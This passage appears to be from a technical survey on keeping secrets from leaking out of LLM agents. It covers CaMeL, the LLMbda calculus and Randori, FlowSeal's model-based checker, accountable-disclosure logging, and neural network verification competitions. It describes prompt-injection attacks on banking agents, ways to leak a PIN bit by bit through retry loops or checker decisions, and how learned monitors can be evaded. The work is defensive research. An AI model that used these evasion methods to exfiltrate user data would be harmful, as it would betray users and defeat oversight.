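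Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a secret when a program encodes it by leaving a variable unchanged. Their example adapts a puzzle from the 1970s. The attacker wants to know whether the balance is above a threshold. The program starts with two public variables, `rich` and `tmp`, both set to true. CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program actually changes the variable inside a branch that depends on a secret.

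| Step | Balance above threshold | Balance at or below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > threshold: tmp = False` | Runs: `tmp` is false and secret | Skipped: `tmp` stays true and public |
| `if tmp: rich = False` | Skipped: `rich` stays true and public | Runs: `rich` is false and public |
| `if rich: send_email(...)` | Sends the e-mail | Sends nothing |

In the first run, the decision to leave `rich` unchanged depended on the secret, but no assignment took place, so the interpreter had nothing to label. In the second run, the program had written nothing secret to `tmp`. In both runs, `rich` ends up public with a value that reveals the answer, and the final check passes. Each run looks correct by itself, so the leak is visible only by comparing the two.

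The usual fix is to stop the program as soon as it tries to change something public inside a secret branch. The LLMbda calculus does this for its conversations with the model. Under this rule, the program in the table would stop at the first step if the balance is above the threshold. The e-mail never goes out, but an attacker who can tell that the program stopped still learns one bit.

Most theorems about information flow allow that bit to leak. The leak may not matter much in a single run, but it is dangerous when software retries failed runs. CaMeL restarts its interpreter after a failure using an ordinary Python loop, which is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but the loop still detects the failure. A program could test one binary digit of the PIN per attempt and trigger a failure by doing something forbidden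 if the digit is 1, which would reveal the whole PIN in fourteen attempts.

Keeping the loop inside the tracked program prevents this leak. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their calculus, first tests its code on an imitation of the bank with harmless data, and rewrites the code until it works. It then runs the code on real data, and a failure at that point ends the run. The leak would return if the bank's web server automatically restarted failed conversations, because the theorem covers only one run at a time.

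### Noninterference for runs that may not finish

The theorem about the LLMbda calculus has to allow for both random replies and runs that stop early. Let $\mu(q)$ be the probability that a run finishes with the observer seeing $q$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the run never finishes, either because it loops forever or because a check stopped it. Let $\nu$ be the corresponding probabilities for a second secret. Garby and colleagues call $\mu$ and $\nu$ compatible if there is some $\omega$ with

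$$\mu(q)\le\omega(q),\qquad \nu(q)\le\omega(q)\quad\text{for every }q,\qquad \sum_q\omega(q)\le 1.$$

Two distributions are compatible if they could be made identical just by letting more of the failed runs finish. A program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference if any two starting points that look the same to the observer lead to compatible distributions.

Suppose the assistant behaves as follows under two PINs:

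| Outcome | First PIN | Second PIN | Smallest $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal greeting | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Informal greeting | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Does not finish | 0.1 | 0.3 | |

The last column adds up to 1, so the distributions are compatible and the definition permits this behaviour. The definition forbids the earlier assistant, which always finishes and greets formally with probability 0.6 under one PIN and 0.4 under another. For that assistant, $\omega$ would have to assign at least 0.6 to each greeting, for a total of 1.2, which is more than 1. For programs that always finish, compatible distributions must be equal, and the property becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference.

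Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which required equal probabilities among only the runs that finish. It would reject the example in the table, where two thirds of the finished runs are formal under the first PIN and all are formal under the second. A check that stops some runs can cause such a difference even when the program computes its replies without using the secret.

Compatibility also limits how much the finished runs can reveal. Since $\omega$ is at least as large as both $\mu$ and $\nu$, the gap between them at any $q$ is at most $(\omega(q)-\mu(q))+(\omega(q)-\nu(q))$. If the runs fail to finish with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, then $\mu$ adds up to 0.9 and $\nu$ to 0.7, and the statistical distance satisfies

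$$\tfrac12\sum_q|\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\;\le\;\tfrac12\bigl((1-0.9)+(1-0.7)\bigr)=0.2.$$

In general, the bound is the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. The distance for the greetings in the table equals this bound, since $\tfrac12(0.1+0.3)=0.2$. It doesn't count the failure itself, so if the observer can see that a run failed, the distance grows by half the difference between 0.1 and 0.3, to 0.3. An agent whose checks often stop it therefore has a weaker guarantee than one that nearly always finishes.

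To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret and substitutes an empty value. Skipping can only make a program finish more often, so the resulting distribution is at least as large as the original. It is also the same for both secrets, because only the skipped parts used them. This common distribution is the $\omega$ that the definition requires.

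### What Lean checked and what the proof assumes

The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including programs that request code from a model and run it. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs of the theorem and of the bound on statistical distance. The interpreter that runs Randori is itself a Lean function, and Garby and colleagues proved separately that its outcomes have the distribution that the noninterference theorem describes.

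The proof assumes nothing about the model's good behaviour. The model may obey every planted instruction or write malicious code. The assumptions concern how its replies come about:

- The probability of each reply depends only on the text of the conversation so far. A provider that carried memories from one conversation to another would violate this, because a secret could then return with a public label.
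- The same probabilities apply whatever the secret is. A model trained on the secret falls outside the theorem.
- To connect the theorem to the interpreter, each reply must also be a fresh random draw, and the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to exactly 1.

The proof also treats the request to the model's provider as a mathematical function. In practice, unverified code sends the request over the internet and returns the answer. The calculus simplifies tools too, modeling a bank account as data inside the program, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include real external services. Someone also has to label the data correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

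Programs sometimes need to act on untrusted data, so the calculus has an instruction called `endorse` that marks a value as trusted, the integrity counterpart of declassification. A second theorem establishes that no use of `endorse` weakens the protection of secrets. The theorem doesn't extend to integrity, because endorsed values are allowed to affect trusted actions by design. However, code that runs under an untrusted control-flow label can't use `endorse` to produce trusted values, so an attacker gains nothing by getting a model to output the instruction after processing the attacker's text.

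### Two successes in 1,296 attacks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not complete, so the totals differ:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
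|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Randori's planner had endorsed the file's contents before anyone read them, because the task was impossible otherwise. The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no integrity guarantee for endorsed data. Without endorsement, the label check blocks the attack, but it would also block an honest bill. CaMeL's designers reported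 a similar successful attack on their own system and didn't count it among the attacks they meant to stop.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about the labels than its totals suggest. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never include, so separating the planner from the data is usually enough to defeat it. With its checks off, CaMeL relied on that separation alone, and only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. The other 47 combinations are the main test of the checks. Even a perfect score on them supports only a resistance rate of at least about 92%, with 95% confidence, and only against attacks like the benchmark's.

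*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's results as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But in these banking reruns, the checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Other systems also complete fewer tasks when policies are enforced. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies through Haskell's type system. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

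Randori avoids most of this loss, but the comparison with CaMeL somewhat favors Randori. It enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may endorse data whenever it judges this necessary. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori's score fell from 36 to 30 tasks with Qwen and from 31 to 26 with MiMo. With so few tasks, each score is uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way, so the large gap between Randori and CaMeL with checks is more convincing than the smaller gaps.

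### Letting a model decide what may leave

The bank could try to recover more usefulness by having a second model read each outgoing message and release it if it reveals nothing secret. This is declassification by a learned checker. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called FlowSeal, for personal assistants that hold other people's private records.

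FlowSeal's ordinary code intercepts every tool call, so the assistant can't skip the check. Once the assistant has read a protected record, everything it writes carries a raised label. It may send content $c$ to a destination $d$ only if the label of $c$ is at or below that of $d$, written $\ell(c)\sqsubseteq\ell(d)$, or if a checker returns "SAFE". The checker receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation in which someone may have persuaded the assistant to write it. The accompanying theorem is that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised destination unless the checker wrongly returns "SAFE".

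The proof is short because the difficult part is in the exception. The labels never allow a message to an unknown recipient, so the checker alone decides whether it is sent. The guarantee is therefore limited by the checker's error rate, which Shim and colleagues could measure but not prove.

The evaluation of FlowSeal used attacks in which the attacker never openly asks for a secret. In one, the attacker shares a page of true and false statements about someone's health and asks the assistant to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. This attack extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items from an assistant protected only by a carefully written prompt, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. In another, the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. FlowSeal reduced leakage from that attack from 52.2% to 0.5%.

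Shim and colleagues then replaced the checker with fixed answers and repeated the shared-document attack:

| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always blocks unknown recipients | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allows them | 24.9% | 79.4% |

All of the system's usefulness in this test, and most of its security, depended on the checker. The middle row is puzzling because the theorem implies that nothing leaks to an unauthorised destination if the checker never answers "SAFE", yet the experiment recorded leaks in about 6 of 315 runs. Either the model that graded the runs made mistakes, or information escaped by a route that the formal model leaves out, but Shim and colleagues don't say which.

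FlowSeal also often withheld records it should have shared. When the owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, while four defences based on prompts or model-run filters disclosed between 61% and 86%.

An average error rate on test attacks doesn't bound the success of an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of fooling the checker, an attacker who made 139 attempts would have just over a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also look for the kinds of text that the checker handles badly. Shim and colleagues report that the checker sometimes misses paraphrases, and suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. Their analysis excludes prompt injection, but the checker reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and that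 text could contain instructions aimed at the checker.

Even a checker that makes no mistakes can leak a secret. Suppose it blocks exactly the messages that contain the customer's four-digit PIN, and an attacker gets the assistant to post lists of numbers on a shared page. A list of half the possible PINs appears only if the real one isn't in it. By halving the remaining candidates each time, the attacker finds the PIN in 14 posts. As with CaMeL's retry loop, the decision to block depends on the secret, and the attacker can see the decision as often as they like.

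One alternative is to record each release instead of judging it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks each user's data through an agent running in protected hardware. Before any of the data leaves, the system writes the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason to a log that the user can inspect and the provider can't secretly alter. This made tasks on an agent benchmark take about 0.4% longer. In a demonstration, a web page tricked the agent into sending a user's secret to a stranger while the agent was looking up a café's opening hours. The system let the request through, but the user could find the secret in the log afterwards.

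## Proving a property of the trained weights

The tracker labels every reply as dependent on the whole context because it can't follow a computation through the network. If the network is small enough, a network verifier can analyze that computation. The verifier is a program that takes the network's trained weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. If the condition is that the output stays the same when only the secret changes, a successful proof establishes noninterference for the network itself, so its output no longer needs a secret label.

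### Bounds on a network with two hidden neurons

Suppose the bank uses a tiny network to score payment requests from shops. Its inputs are the requested amount $x$ and the customer's balance $s$, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The shop knows $x$ and sees the score $y$, and $s$ is secret. The network computes

$$h_1=\max(0,x+s),\qquad h_2=\max(0,s),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

The function $\max(0,z)$ is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

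The simplest verifiers replace every number with an interval and work forward through the layers. Since $x+s$ lies in $[0,2]$, so does $h_1$, and $h_2$ lies in $[0,1]$. The smallest $h_1$ minus the largest $h_2$ is $-1$, and the largest $h_1$ minus the smallest $h_2$ is 2, so $y$ lies in $[-1,2]$. This bound is correct but useless, because it allows the scores for two different balances to differ by 3. The method ignores the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $s$. To reach $-1$, the balance would have to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations".

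Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping each neuron as a formula in the inputs. Neither $x+s$ nor $s$ is ever negative here, so the ReLUs change nothing, and

$$y=(x+s)-s=x.$$

The balance cancels. This proves that the score reveals nothing about it, for every amount and every pair of balances in the set.

In larger networks, many ReLUs receive inputs that may be positive or negative. If the input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, no single line matches the ReLU, so the verifier encloses it between two:

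$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

It substitutes these lines into the next layer's formulas, using the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight, until it has two linear formulas that bound the output from above and below. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and some verifiers search for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

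### Splitting into cases

Even the best lines may be too loose. Consider another score,

$$y=x-s+\max(0,s-\tfrac12)-\max(0,\tfrac12-s).$$

The two ReLU terms together always equal $s-\frac12$, so $y=x-\frac12$ and nothing leaks. But the tightest linear bounds only place $y$ between $x-0.75$ and $x-0.25$, so they don't rule out two balances producing scores 0.5 apart.

The verifier can split the problem at $s=\frac12$. In each half, one ReLU outputs 0 and the other passes its input through unchanged, so the formulas are exact and both give $y=x-\frac12$. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits the cases that remain unproved, and repeats. It can be slow, because $k$ undecided ReLUs allow up to $2^k$ combinations, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 of them. In practice, good bounds settle many combinations at once.

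A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the last example shows. Adding splitting makes them complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors. Soundness is essential for secrecy, while an incomplete verifier only leaves some safe networks without a proof.

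### Why some small networks are hard

*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced an early verifier and is usually cited for the result that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether any input in a given set produces an output in a given set is NP-complete. This means that one can check a proposed input quickly, but a method that always found such an input quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none. A security proof must show that no such input exists, which is the complementary problem and is coNP-complete.

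Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof. To show that answers are quick to check, Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the answer, without showing that it has few enough digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Given that list, only linear inequalities remain, and known algorithms solve those in polynomial time. Verification therefore also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

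The other half encodes logical formulas as networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input that should be 1 or 0, and a clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" becomes

$$1-\max(0,1-a-b-c),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true, so a verifier that can tell whether the sum reaches that number can solve the logic problem. The difficulty is to exclude inputs such as 0.4, which are neither true nor false. The original construction let every value between 0 and 1 through. Sälzer and Lange added a term that is 0 only when the input is exactly 0 or 1, and Katz and colleagues fixed this flaw in a slightly different way in a longer version of their paper.

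Restricting the network's shape doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays hard with one layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that bounding the output is coNP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers four neurons wide.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases need not depend on finely tuned weights that no training run would produce. It proves, under a standard assumption about NP, that if a little random noise is added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the construction keeps the network's largest output at least $m/60$ away from the safety threshold. This gap grows with the network, so the noise is very unlikely to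 close it. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained ones are hard.

Checking secrecy is at least as hard as checking that a network's output stays within a limit. For any network $g(x)$ and limit $\tau$, we can build $y=\max(0,\,g(x)-\tau-s)$. If $g(x)$ never exceeds $\tau$, then $y$ is always 0 and reveals nothing about $s$. If $g(x)$ exceeds $\tau$ for some $x$, then raising $s$ from 0 to 1 lowers $y$ at that $x$. A program that could always decide whether $y$ depends on $s$ could therefore also decide whether $g(x)$ ever exceeds $\tau$.

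Measuring the size of a leak can also be hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input, is NP-hard even with two layers. With three layers, approximating it within a constant factor is also NP-hard.

### Comparing two copies

Suppose retraining changes the last weight of the first network from $-1$ to $-0.9$. The score becomes

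$$y=h_1-0.9\,h_2=x+0.1\,s.$$

A shop that sees the score can now calculate the balance as $s=10(y-x)$. A shop that sees only whether the request triggers an extra check, which happens when $y\ge0.5$, can still learn about the balance. If it requests $x=0.45$, the check occurs exactly when $s\ge0.5$. The shop can then halve the range of possible balances with each further request by choosing amounts between 0.4 and 0.5.

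To detect this leak, the verifier can apply the two-copy technique for noninterference to the network. With the same amount $x$ in both copies and balances $s$ and $s'$, it looks for values with

$$y\ge0.5\quad\text{and}\quad y'<0.5.$$

Here the verifier would find, for instance, $x=0.45$, $s=1$ and $s'=0$, which give scores of 0.55 and 0.45. The balance can add at most 0.1 to the score, so no such values would exist if the bank's software refused amounts from 0.4 up to but not including 0.5. The verifier could then prove that the decision to check a request doesn't depend on the balance.

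A proof that the two scores are always within 0.1 of each other would not be enough, because the threshold can turn a tiny difference into different yes-or-no answers. The verifier also has to track how the copies are related. In the original network, each copy's score can be anything from 0 to 1, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 1. The verifier needs the formulas $y=x$ and $y'=x$ to prove that the difference is always 0.

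### From fairness to secrecy

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relational properties" for conditions on several related runs. One of its examples is fairness, which requires that a network's output not depend too much on a protected attribute such as gender. If the output must not depend on gender at all, fairness is noninterference with gender as the secret. Proofs of either property can miss what other inputs reveal. A proof that varies only the gender field doesn't cover what a first name reveals, just as a proof that varies only the balance field doesn't cover a spending limit that the bank set according to the balance.

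Global robustness, another relational property, requires any two nearby inputs to produce similar outputs. Most verification work is about local robustness, where the proof covers one sample input and its close neighbours. Local robustness is a poor fit for secrecy. A proof of it might show that the score barely changes when a balance goes from £500 to £501, but the bank also needs to hide the difference between £5 and £5,000.

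Until recently, verifiers had no standard input format for such questions. Most use a language called VNN-LIB, whose first version assumed a single network with one input and one output. Researchers got around this by merging copies of the network into one large network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging prevents a verifier from reusing bounds from one copy in the other, and that the merged file isn't the one people deploy.

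Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version that December, and the annual verification competition first used it in 2026. A query can now declare several networks. The question about the bank's score looks like this, leaving out a version line and the limits on each input:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
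(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (>= B[0] 0.5))
(assert (< D[0] 0.5))
```

`A` and `C` each hold an amount and a balance. The line `equal-to` requires both declarations to use the same network file, and the first assertion makes the amounts equal. The query describes a leak, so the bank wants the answer "unsatisfiable", which means that no inputs produce that leak. The type `real` lets the verifier ignore the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

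Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares two networks with the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues intend it for checking that a network behaves the same after retraining or compression. The bank could use it to compare a small model trained on all its old messages with one trained on all but a particular customer's messages. A proof that the two always behave alike would apply only to those two sets of weights, not to the next training run or any other customer.

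### What verifiers solved in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The main track had 3,373 of the problems:

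| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Share of problems solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries an attack and then linear bounds, without branching. It found most of the violations the winner found but proved only about a quarter as many properties.

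Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of very small networks, on which the top two tools solved every problem. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the remaining problems. Tools have improved substantially on older problems. One benchmark uses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in this benchmark within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

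How hard a property is to prove often depends less on the number of parameters than on how much the inputs can vary and how many ReLUs that leaves undecided. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter image classifier, and some of those properties let only one pixel vary. But it solved only 38 of 60 problems on six smaller image classifiers that the organisers had selected partly because earlier attempts had timed out.

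The competition also included problems with two networks, all based on the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. In the benchmark that compares networks with different weights, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted the other four. The monotonicity benchmark compares two copies of a network to check that raising an input never moves the output the wrong way. Four tools found violations in all 50 of its problems, so it tests how well tools find violations but not whether they can prove monotonicity. Another benchmark, on networks that help run databases and video streaming, includes provable monotonicity properties, and α,β-CROWN proved every property in it.

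### Wrong answers and a verifier written by AI

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 incorrect answers, partly because a late bug corrupted the violations it reported. These totals include both false proofs and invalid or missing violations. Only a false proof would lead the bank to trust a leaky network.

False proofs are also harder to catch than false violations. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on it, with a small allowance for rounding in the output. But they usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid violation. Two benchmarks help because their answers are known. One encodes logical formulas as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and the other contains violations that ordinary attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's 14 errors came from the first and α,β-CROWN's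 single error from the second.

A tool can score well on benchmarks without producing proofs. SobolBox tests sample inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says these answers are unsound. It still earned full marks on two benchmarks and gave only two incorrect answers overall.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came within 3% of the winner's score and gave no incorrect answers. But when a verifier is built this way, a reader can't assume that anyone examined every line of it, which strengthens the case for proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

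### The conditions attached to a proof

These verifiers need the weights, so the bank can't run the check itself if it rents its language model from a company that keeps the weights private. Even with the weights, the bank has to repeat the check whenever they change, as the step from $-1$ to $-0.9$ showed. A proof that treats the network as hostile doesn't require the weights and doesn't have to be repeated when they change.

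The proof also covers only the stated set of inputs. The original network, with a last weight of $-1$, reveals nothing when the amount is between 0 and 1. But if someone enters a refund as $x=-1$, then $h_1=\max(0,s-1)=0$ and $h_2=s$, so the score is $-s$, the negative of the customer's balance. The software around the network has to reject every input outside the set covered by the proof.

Finally, someone has to express the property in numbers. This is easy for an amount or a balance but difficult for language, as in the benchmark that supplied almost a third of the competition's main track. Its networks sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere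 in the smallest box containing the points for various rewordings of a sentence.

The top two tools proved 418 of these properties and found violations of the other 662. But a violation may be a point that doesn't correspond to any actual sentence, and a natural rewording may fall outside the box. The verified part has only about 4,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, even though an attacker would choose that model's input text.

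### How far transformers are from a secrecy proof

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer's attention layers compute how much weight each token should give to the others, then average information from them using those weights. Both these attention weights and the information depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities.

Products are harder to bound than ReLUs. If $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from 0 to 1, the best linear bounds on $ab$ at $a=b=\frac12$ are 0 and $\frac12$, while the true value is $\frac14$. Splitting the ranges of $a$ and $b$ tightens these bounds but never makes them exact, whereas splitting a ReLU's input range at 0 makes its bounds exact. The remaining errors can grow from layer to layer.

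The competition's main transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and at most three layers. Its designers simplified one standard component to make verification easier. The properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range, and the designers excluded properties that a basic method could prove or an attack could refute. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark has almost no known violations, so false proofs would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere. Another benchmark includes some larger networks that contain transformers, but they have only five inputs.

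A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than these classifiers. Ladner and colleagues cite efforts by NeuralSAT's developers to verify large GPT models, but there are obstacles besides size to proving that an assistant keeps a PIN secret.

The proof would have to cover every message a customer might type, and the bank can't test them one by one. To cover them all at once, a verifier could draw a box around the numbers that represent every possible token in every position. The box would be enormous and most points in it would match no text, so the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. Changing a PIN also replaces whole tokens, which is a larger disturbance than making a pixel slightly brighter.

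Even a perfect verifier would probably find that the property is false. In standard attention, every token the network is allowed to use receives a weight above zero, so the PIN affects the calculation at least slightly. The effect could cancel out later, as the balance did in the first example, but that example required weights of exactly 1 and $-1$, and ordinary training does not push weights toward such exact cancellation.

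The bank could instead try to bound the leak. Suppose a verifier proves that, after any text, switching the PIN changes the probabilities of the next token by a statistical distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The distance for a reply of $n$ tokens is then at most $n\varepsilon$. To keep an attacker's advantage to at most 0.01 for a 500-token reply, the bank would need $\varepsilon\le0.00002$. The network calculates a score for each possible token, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Changing every score by at most $\delta$ moves the probabilities by a distance of at most $\delta/2$. A proof that switching the PIN never changes any score by more than 0.00004, whatever the customer types, would therefore be enough.

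Properties are also harder to prove when a network runs in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies small ReLU networks that receive their own output as their next input. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can approximate the worst output in every case. A language model also receives its own output, but its vocabulary and context are limited. The number of cases is therefore finite, though still far too large to check them all.

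## Replacing the network with a simpler model that can be analysed

If a language model is too large for a network verifier, the bank could look for a stand-in, such as a short program or a small automaton, that behaves like the network and is simple enough to analyse. The secrecy proof would be about the stand-in, so the bank would also need to show that the result holds for the network. Computational soundness theorems do this for encryption, where the symbolic model's boxes stand in for real ciphertexts.

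### How close the stand-in has to be

Let $N_s(x)$ be the distribution of the network's replies when the secret is $s$ and the conversation so far is $x$, and let $M_s(x)$ be the corresponding distribution for the simpler model. Suppose the statistical distance between $N_s(x)$ and $M_s(x)$ is at most $d$ for every $x$ and $s$. An attacker sends $q$ messages, choosing each one after reading the earlier replies, and then outputs a bit.

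Fix the secret and imagine a series of experiments. In experiment $i$, the stand-in writes the first $i$ replies and the network writes the rest. Two neighbouring experiments differ only in the source of one reply, so the probability that the attacker outputs 1 changes by at most $d$ between them. Going from all network to all stand-in takes $q$ steps and changes the probability by at most $qd$. The advantage compares two secrets, so this cost arises twice:

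$$\mathrm{Adv}_N\;\le\;\mathrm{Adv}_M+2qd.$$

With $d=0.001$ and $q=100$, the loss is 0.2, so even if the stand-in satisfies noninterference exactly, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker's advantage against the network is at most 0.2. To reduce the loss to 0.01, the bank would need $d\le0.00005$. If replies are 500 tokens long, a distance of at most $10^{-7}$ per token would be enough.

The bound is close to the truth in some cases. Suppose the attacker knows that the PIN is either 4821 or 7350, and the network prints the real one in one reply out of 500. The stand-in behaves the same way, except that when it prints a PIN it picks between the two at random, so it reveals nothing about which is real. The distance between the network and the stand-in is 0.001. After 100 replies from the network, the attacker has seen the real PIN with probability $1-0.998^{100}\approx0.18$.

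The value $d$ has to bound the distance for every message the attacker can choose. An average over ordinary messages is enough only against an eavesdropper who reads other people's conversations but can't influence them. If a single phrase makes the network print the PIN when the stand-in wouldn't, then $d=1$. This requirement is especially hard to meet for systems that give a fixed yes-or-no answer, because the distance at each input is either 0 or 1. A stand-in that agrees with such a system on 99.9% of inputs still has $d=1$, so the bound guarantees nothing.

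### Extracting an automaton by asking questions

A finite automaton would be an excellent replacement for the network. It has a fixed number of states, changes state as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the input according to the state it ends in. Suppose a 10-state automaton starts in a different state for each of two secrets. An input reveals which secret was used if one copy accepts it and the other rejects it. An analyst can look for such an input by running both copies on the same symbols and checking every pair of states they can reach. There are at most 100 pairs, so the check finishes even though inputs can have any length.

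Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract such automata from recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the state vector, after each. They use L*, an algorithm from 1987 that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question:

- Does the network accept this string?
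- Is this proposed automaton equivalent to the network, and if not, on which string do they differ?

Running the network answers any question of the first kind. L* uses the answers to group the beginnings of strings into states. It keeps two beginnings in the same state until it finds an ending that, when added to both, makes the network accept one string and reject the other.

Nobody has a practical way to answer the equivalence question exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it by comparing L*'s automaton with a second one. To build the second automaton, they divide the space of state vectors into regions and treat each region as a state. When the two automata disagree about a string, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If L*'s automaton was wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, they split one of them and compare again.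 The process stops when the two automata agree, although Weiss and colleagues say that both may still differ from the network.

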